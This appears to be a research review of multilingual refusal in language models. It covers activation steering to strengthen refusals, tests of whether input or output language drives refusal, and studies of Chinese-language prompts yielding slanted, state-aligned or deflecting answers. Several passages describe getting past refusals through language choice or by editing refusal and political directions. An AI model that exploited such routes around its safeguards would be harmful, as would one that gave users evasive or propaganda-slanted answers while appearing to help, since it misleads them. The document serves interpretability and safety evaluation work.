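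Other interventions acted directly on the late layers, where the expert layers promoted refusal and attention in the last layer worked against it. Halving the output of that attention step made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and one of 35 harmless requests. It also raised perplexity on ordinary English text by 9%. Doubling the output of the last expert layer more than doubled perplexity and produced degraded text instead of clean refusals.

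Part of this pattern also appears in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which answered 7% of harmful prompts in English and 28% in the Indian languages. It had a late expert layer that promoted refusal and an attention step that opposed it. Amplifying the late experts brought refusals to at most 59% before the text became incoherent. How well a repair works therefore depends on the model, even when the parts involved look similar.

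### Extending English safeguards by steering

If languages share a refusal direction, developers could strengthen it in languages where they have no safety data. Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, tried this with a unit vector $v$ computed from 100 harmful and 50 harmless English prompts:

$$h'=h+\max(0,\ \alpha-h\cdot v)\,v.$$

The edit raises any coordinate below $\alpha$ to exactly $\alpha$ and leaves higher ones unchanged. A harmless request at 0 and a harmful one at 2.5 therefore both end up at 4 if $\alpha=4$. Along this direction, the model can no longer tell them apart, so a high setting risks making it refuse everything. The table shows the change in refusals for 100 harmful prompts per language (90 in Igala), and the share of 50 harmless prompts that the steered model refused:

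| Model | Language | Change in refusals of harmful prompts | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yoruba | +100 points | Not measured |
| Mistral-7B | Igala | +75 | 6% |
| Mistral-7B | Yoruba | +25 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Igala | +49 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hausa | +51 | 50% |
| Llama-3-8B | Igala | +81 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Arabic | −10 | 0% |

According to the paper's summary, wrongful refusals stay below 8% for Mistral and Qwen, but for Qwen this holds only in some languages and settings. At the strength that gave the largest gain in Hausa, Qwen refused half of the harmless prompts. Llama-3-8B refused all the harmless prompts in Igala, so its gain there has no practical use. Using a sparse-autoencoder feature disturbed that model's predictions less and still produced a 62-point gain in Igala, but Faruna did not measure how many harmless prompts the model then refused.

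Many of the added refusals in the smaller models were not genuine. In a manual check of 128 answers, most of those from the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models said that the model was unsure of the language, so the gains in the table are upper limits. Of the answers checked from the 70-billion-parameter model, 92% in Yoruba and 84% in Igala were genuine refusals.

How much steering reduces general ability is also uncertain. Faruna reports losses below 0.35 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the detailed results include a loss of 0.98 points for Mistral. That test used a strength of $\alpha=2$, whereas Mistral's gains in the table required $\alpha=25$. For Qwen, the strongest setting tested on MMLU was $\alpha=40$, compared with $\alpha=70$ in the table. There are no MMLU results for the steered 70B model.

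Faruna attributes the failure in Arabic to a refusal direction that differs from the English one. Wang and colleagues, however, found that the English direction also controls refusal in Arabic. They chose the layer by testing many candidates, while Faruna used one fixed layer for each model, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Other methods change the model itself. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, 2026) edits weights connected to a small set of "safety neurons" without further training. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to ordinary safety training that aligns the model's representations of different languages. Training of this kind could in principle move the representations of harmful and harmless requests further apart in the weaker languages, which adding one vector to every activation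 cannot do.

### Whether refusal follows the input or the output language

In most of these experiments, the prompt and the answer are in the same language, so either could cause the gap. Nawal and colleagues come closest to separating them. Their models first decided whether to open a web page for a harmful request, then wrote an answer. The researchers changed one language at a time:

| Language changed | Held fixed | Result |
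|---|---|---|
| Request | English page, no required answer language | Ten models opened the page for 67.4% of harmful requests on average, compared with 46.9% in English |
| Page | English request, no required answer language | No consistent increase in harmful answers |
| Answer | English request and translated page | Harmful answers from four closed models rose from 50.3% to 57.4% |

The last row is the clearest evidence that the output language matters. The request was in English both times, but the models gave harmful answers more often when they had to write in the language of the page. The increase was 12.3 points for Chinese and Hindi (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 15.5), but only 1.4 points for Igbo and Swahili, which could be due to chance. About half of the answers that became harmful had been refusals when the model had to answer in English.

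Judges may be stricter in some languages than in others, so the researchers also translated the answers into English and scored them again. The rate still rose, from 50.3% to 56.3%. A remaining weakness is that the models received the language instruction before choosing whether to open the page. The comparison therefore covers only requests for which they opened it both times.

The first row suggests that the input language matters too, because the models decided whether to open a page before writing any answer, and the instructions for using the tool stayed in English. When requests were in Igbo instead of English, the four closed models opened pages for 73.3% of harmful requests instead of 39.1%, while the rate for harmless requests stayed near 95%. A model can still refuse after reading a page, so these rates don't measure how often the models helped.

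Even this decision doesn't completely isolate the effect of the input language. When the request was in Chinese or Hindi, the closed models wrote only 5.8% of their answers in English, and models can represent the output language before they produce the first word. The researchers never required an English answer to a translated request, so none of their experiments varies the input language while holding the output language fixed.

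In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) split 190 harmful requests into the asking phrase and the harmful content, then translated one part into Chinese or Spanish and left the other in English. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, the refusal rate differed by at most about five percentage points depending on which part was translated, and the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For GPT-5.4-mini, it differed by less than two points.

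Mistral Small 4 was the exception, with a difference of 13.7 points for Spanish. The two parts differ in length as well as meaning, so more Spanish text could account for some of this difference. The experiment also did not hold the output language fixed.

A complete test would give the same harmful requests in English and Chinese and require answers in each language, for four combinations in total. Researchers could then patch the language heads to switch the output language without changing the prompt. If the rate of refusal changed too, that would show that the output language directly affects whether the model refuses. If only the language of the refusals changed, the gap in refusals between languages would more likely come from how the model processes the request.

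## English and Chinese prompts on politically sensitive questions

A refusal is easy to recognise, but a model can also withhold information while appearing to answer. Researchers have studied this mainly with questions about Chinese politics, which the same model may handle differently in English and Chinese. One such question is "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?", the year the Chinese army killed pro-democracy protesters in Beijing. A model can respond in at least four ways:

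| Kind of response | Example |
|---|---|
| Refusal | The model writes that it can't discuss the topic |
| Deflection | It describes the square's architecture or points the user to official sources |
| Slanted answer | It writes that the government restored order and protected stability |
| Factual answer | It describes the protests and the killings |

If policy selection, the choice between these responses, depends on the input language, a test in English can miss what users see in Chinese.

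### From detecting a topic to selecting a policy

In Frank's account, a model selects a policy after it detects a sensitive topic and before it writes a response, so it can have the facts and still not state them. In Yi-1.5-9B, probes could identify political prompts, but the model refused none of them in English and only about one in 16 in Chinese. Frank concludes that the model detects political topics but hasn't learned to censor them.

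To test for a causal link, Frank computed a political direction from sensitive prompts and matched controls, using the same method as for the refusal direction for harmful requests. Editing this direction in four models stopped their refusals, and according to the paper, three of them then answered accurately. The effect was smaller in a human-coded panel of 32 answers from several models, where accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 and evasive ones fell from six to four.

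The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, started to make things up. It replaced Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor, for instance, and 39% of its answers described the wrong event. Frank suggests that the direction in this model also carries factual knowledge. The strength of the edit may be another reason. For a unit direction $v$, Frank uses

$$h'=h-\alpha(h\cdot v)v,\qquad\text{so}\qquad h'\cdot v=(1-\alpha)(h\cdot v).$$

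Setting $\alpha=1$ would remove the direction, but the tests on Qwen3-8B used values from 2 to 20. At $\alpha=8$, a coordinate of 3 becomes −21, so the edit pushes the model far in the opposite direction. Editing a safety direction at comparable strengths produced no wrong events, so strength alone doesn't explain the errors. Still, the experiment can't cleanly separate the model's policy from its knowledge.

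### A comparison with 16 Chinese and 32 English prompts

Frank then compared responses in the two languages. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the Chinese answers that were not refusals from 1 (neutral) to 5 (entirely in line with the Chinese Communist Party's position):

| Model | Slant of Chinese answers | Refused in English | Refused in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4B and 9B | 5.00 | 0% | 0% |
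| Qwen3-8B | 4.83 | 12.5% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.33 | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| GLM-Z1 | 3.75 | 0% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 3.54 | 0% | 12.5% |
| Phi-4 | 1.83 | 0% | 18.8% |
| GLM-4 | 1.08 | 0% | 18.8% |

GLM-Z1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, gave detailed and accurate answers to all the English prompts, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese, it refused prompts about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship. The Qwen3.5 models refused no prompts in either language, so a test that counts only refusals would rate them as uncensored, but their Chinese answers received the highest possible score for slant.

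However, the Chinese prompts are more hostile on average than the English ones. The 32 English prompts cover eight topics at four levels of intensity: neutral, pointed, accusatory and provocative. The 16 Chinese prompts cover the same topics but only at the accusatory and provocative levels. Hostile wording could therefore make the refusal rate higher for the Chinese prompts even if language had no effect.

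Qwen3-8B illustrates the problem. If its English rate covers all 32 prompts, the two rates correspond to the same number of refusals:

$$0.125\times32=4,\qquad 0.25\times16=4.$$

All four English prompts that the model refused may have been accusatory or provocative. If so, it refused four of 16 comparable prompts in each language, and the difference between its overall refusal rates, 12.5% in English and 25% in Chinese, comes entirely from the choice of prompts.

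This problem doesn't affect GLM-Z1's result, because the model refused none of the 32 English prompts, including the 16 hostile ones. But its 18.8% refusal rate in Chinese represents only three refusals. If each refusal were equally likely in either language, all three would be in Chinese one time in eight. Of the six models that refused nothing in English, four refused some Chinese prompts, with 11 refusals between them. This is stronger evidence, although they all received the same 16 prompts.

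Frank's survey of 46 models shows how misleading small samples can be. With eight prompts, Moonshot's Kimi-K2 appeared to censor questions about China 88 percentage points more often than similar questions about other countries. With 32 prompts, the difference was nine points.

The paper's refusal counts are also inconsistent. Another of its tables gives four refusals out of 16 for GLM-Z1 and Phi-4, but the 18.8% rate implies three.

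The slant scores have different weaknesses. In a related task, the Gemini judge labelled 43 of 96 answers as evasive, and a human rater agreed on only 14 of them. Human coding of Chinese answers does support the main differences between models, with propaganda found in 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, 78% of DeepSeek-R1's and none of GLM-4's. But the language comparison includes slant scores only for Chinese, so it doesn't show how much more slanted answers were in Chinese than in English. The Qwen3.5 models also gave slanted answers in English.

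### Gate and amplifier heads

Frank's follow-up, *How Alignment Routes*, looks for the attention heads involved in policy selection. It proposes that a gate head reads the signal for a sensitive topic and passes it to amplifier heads in later layers, which strengthen the tendency to refuse. In Qwen3-8B, the topic signal forms around layers 15 and 16, the gate is in layer 17, and the main amplifiers are in layers 22 and 23. The gate attends to the sensitive words in the prompt, while the amplifiers attend mostly to formatting.

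The paper identified the gate by swapping activations between paired prompts, such as one about Tiananmen Square and one about the Berlin Wall. If $S$ is the signal favouring refusal over an answer, $s$ the sensitive prompt and $c$ its control, the necessity of head $i$ is

$$N_i=\frac{S(s)-S(s,\ a_i\leftarrow a_i^{c})}{S(s)}.$$

Here $a_i^{c}$ is the head's output on the control prompt. The reverse swap tests whether the head's output on the sensitive prompt is sufficient to increase the signal on the control prompt. A gate should pass both tests, but an amplifier should pass only the first, since it strengthens a signal that begins elsewhere.

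The gate in Qwen3-8B had the strongest combined result of the heads tested, but its effects were small. Its necessity was 1.1%, and the reverse swap raised the signal by 0.3%. The result was statistically significant ($p<0.001$), and switching off the gate weakened five of six amplifiers by 5–26%. In Phi-4-mini, switching off a single head didn't change the model's responses, but switching off 26 heads removed 40% of refusals in a test with 30 prompts. Calling one head a "gate" therefore overstates its control. Swapping activations revealed similar patterns in 12 models from six developers, though the heads differed.

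Changing the topic signal had a much larger effect. As Frank weakened it in Qwen3-8B, the refusal rate for Tiananmen prompts fell from 100% to zero, with responses becoming evasive and then factual. Tiananmen was the only one of 15 political topics that the unmodified model consistently refused. It answered all eight prompts about Hong Kong factually, and gave four slanted and four factual answers about Tibet. These prompts were in English, so the way the model responds depends on the topic even within one language.

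In a preliminary test with 16 paired prompts, activation at the gate's layer was 0.33 higher in Chinese than in English for prompts about Tiananmen, and 0.32 higher for prompts about Xi Jinping and the Communist Party. Activation did not differ between the two languages for harmless topics. This stronger signal in Chinese could push more prompts over the threshold for refusal, just as a weaker signal may let harmful requests through in languages such as Yoruba.

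The paper gives no margin of error for these differences and reports no test of whether swapping activations between the Chinese and English versions changes the response. The measurement also covers the whole layer, so the differences may not come from the gate head. The result offers a possible mechanism for Frank's behavioural findings but doesn't confirm it.

### More deflection in Chinese

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, studied requests for help instead of factual questions. Their audit, published in September, used 72 requests about lawful, nonviolent political activity, such as writing a statement about a policy or organising a petition. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and a fictional place, for a total of 216 prompts. Only the place names and the word for the government differed between versions.

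In English, four Chinese-developed models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in a fictional place. The researchers then repeated the experiment in Chinese:

| Measure | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Political answers that deflected | 2.2% | 23.0% |
| Extra refusals when the request concerned China, not a foreign country | 62 points | about 20 points |
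| Extra refusals when the request involved organising people, not just expressing an opinion | 27.1 points | 29.2 points |

The models were about equally reluctant to help with collective action in both languages. But judged by refusals alone, they seemed much less sensitive to requests about China when the prompt was in Chinese, partly because they often deflected instead of refusing, for example by pointing users to official channels or giving heavily qualified help. Counting deflections as failures to help widens the gap in Chinese between requests about China and requests about other countries, but it is still smaller than in English. The audit therefore doesn't support a simple rule that models are stricter in Chinese.

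Refusal and deflection are also hard to tell apart. In one example, Kimi gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels for the same petition in Chinese cities. Liu and colleagues call this a refusal, although it also fits their description of deflection. Two AI reviewers coded all the responses. The researchers resolved the reviewers' disagreements on the English responses, but the coding of the Chinese ones is still preliminary. If the reviewers distinguished refusal from deflection differently in Chinese, some of the rise from 2% to 23% could come from the coding.

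The source of the refusals is also uncertain. The researchers accessed some models through their developers' online services and counted blocks by those services' content filters as refusals. A filter that works differently in Chinese could affect the comparison even if the model selects the same policy in both languages.

The audit also provides behavioural evidence that models can recognise a distinction without acting on it. In English, the Chinese-developed models refused 42% of requests to criticise a government without organising anyone. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether such requests involved collective action, three of the four models correctly answered no 95.2% of the time. Although the refusals and classifications were in different languages, the models evidently can tell criticism from organising.

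### Slanted descriptions in nine vision-language models

The broadest comparison of slanted answers is *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (August 2026). Yang, Liu and colleagues tested seven Chinese and two non-Chinese models and collected 21,708 responses, half to Chinese prompts and half to English prompts with the same meaning. Most prompts asked the model to describe a photograph. Others named a person or event and asked about it without showing an image.

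The researchers counted an answer as state-aligned if it promoted the Chinese government's account of the subject. Calling a detention facility in Xinjiang a vocational training centre is an example. They recorded refusals separately:

| Models | State-aligned, English | State-aligned, Chinese | Refused, English | Refused, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven Chinese | 7.1% | 18.7% | 5.2% | 4.1% |
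| Two non-Chinese | 1.6% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 1.0% |

All nine models gave more state-aligned answers in Chinese, by 3.2 to 26.3 percentage points, while refusals fell slightly on average. The prompts were the same in both languages, unlike in Frank's comparison. The models ran from downloadable weights, so an online service's filter can't explain the difference.

To compare models with very different starting rates, Yang and colleagues modelled the probability $p$ of a state-aligned answer as

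$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha+\gamma\,[\text{Chinese prompt}]+\delta\,[\text{Chinese model}]+\tau_{\text{task}}.$$

Each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 otherwise. A Chinese prompt multiplies the odds of a state-aligned answer by an estimated $e^\gamma=3.67$. That would raise a rate of 1% to 3.6%, and a rate of 20% to 48%, so similar effects of language can look very different in percentage points. $\gamma$ did not differ significantly between Chinese and non-Chinese models, but the estimate is imprecise because there were only two non-Chinese models.

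Whether an answer is state-aligned is a matter of judgement, and pairs of human experts agreed 65% of the time on a sample of 200 responses. The main AI judge, Claude Opus 4.7, flagged only 44% of the answers that most of the experts considered state-aligned, but 86% of its flags were correct by that standard. The true rates of state-aligned answers are therefore probably higher than the rates it measured.

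The researchers argue that missed cases largely cancel out when comparing odds, but this assumes that the judge misses the same proportion in both languages. To account for the whole difference, the judge would have to be about 2.7 times as likely to spot a state-aligned answer in Chinese as in English. That seems unlikely, especially since a second judge, GPT-5.5, also found higher rates in Chinese for all nine models.

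Results also depend on whether the subject is presented in text or in pictures. When a prompt named the subject in text, 36.5% of answers were state-aligned and the models refused 25.0% of the time. When the models were given pictures of the same subjects, the figures were 9.8% and 1.4%. A model that doesn't recognise the event in a photograph can't repeat the official account of it, so the lower rates don't necessarily mean that images make models more truthful.

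In successive Qwen models, slanted answers seem to be replacing refusals. Across four generations of Qwen's vision-language models, state-aligned answers rose from 4.8% to 33.0%, while refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6%, with a low of 2.0% in the third generation. Frank reports a similar change in Qwen's text models, but the starting point is uncertain because the March paper gives Qwen2.5-7B a refusal rate of 6.2% on Chinese prompts, while the April follow-up gives 33% for the same model.

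### Why the prompt language changes the answer

When a prompt is translated from English into Chinese, one version may sound more hostile than the other or use a term that the government prefers. These differences probably add noise to the results from Frank's accusatory prompts and from the requests in the audit by Liu and colleagues. They can't easily explain the results for photographs, where the prompt is a plain instruction to describe the picture, with no political wording. Even when the researchers reduced famous political photographs to silhouettes, 3.7% of Chinese descriptions were state-aligned, compared with 1.1% of English ones.

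Deliberate post-training is a more plausible explanation for Chinese models, because their developers have a legal reason for it. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes rules from 2023 that require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that undermines national unity or social stability. Services offered to the public must pass a security assessment before release. If developers train their models to follow these rules mostly with Chinese examples, the models could follow them more closely in Chinese, just as English safety training can leave gaps in other languages.

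Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the questions, while the five American models each refused less than 3%. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The gap between Chinese and American models shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive topics. This pattern fits targeted restrictions, since a general difference in ability or caution should have affected those topics too.

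According to Frank, the two GLM models share a developer and an architecture but had different post-training. Their Chinese answers scored 1.08 and 3.75 for slant. The scores are rough because they come from 16 prompts and an AI judge, but they suggest that post-training can change how a model answers in Chinese.

Non-Chinese models also change their answers, which post-training in China can't explain. Their training text is a more likely cause. Chinese text repeats the government's positions far more often than English text does, and censorship has removed much of what contradicts them. A model trained on this text may therefore reproduce the official account when prompted in Chinese, without being instructed to.

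Waight, Yang and colleagues tested this explanation in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026). In CulturaX, an open collection of training text, they found 3.1 million Chinese documents that matched material written or coordinated by the Chinese state. These made up 1.64% of all the Chinese documents, but up to 24% of those mentioning political leaders or institutions. When the researchers trained Llama-2-13B further on only 6,400 such documents, its answers to Chinese prompts were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons.

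This is direct evidence that state media can change a model's answers. The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary training, where the same material is mixed with far more text from other sources. But commercial models' answers differ in the expected direction. Human raters who did not know which answer came from which prompt judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. Waight and colleagues also compared 37 countries and found that models were more favourable to a government in the country's own language when its media were less free, a pattern that post-training by Chinese companies would not produce.

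A comparison within Chinese also suggests that source texts affect the answers. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025), Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt gave seven American models the same questions in Simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China, and in Traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong. According to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting around internet censorship, answers in Simplified characters were less opinionated and closer to censored text. Each model showed a significant difference on at least one measure. The text that models learn from in the two scripts comes largely from places with different levels of censorship.

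Pan and Xu reason that if training data caused the restrictions, models should behave very differently in Chinese and English, but they found only modest differences. In the experiment with Llama, however, training on Chinese state media affected answers in other languages too. A model trained on a lot of such text could therefore be slanted in English as well, so a small gap between languages doesn't rule out training data as a cause. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found a small gap when it tested five Chinese models with false claims from state-affiliated media. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* reports that the models repeated the claims or dodged the question 60% of the time in English and 67% in Mandarin.

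The evidence therefore suggests that training text is the main reason both Chinese and non-Chinese models give answers closer to the Chinese government's position when prompted in Chinese. Post-training best explains why models, even those from the same developer, respond so differently to the same Chinese prompt. How much each contributes to the language gap within a particular Chinese model is still unknown, because its developer controls both.
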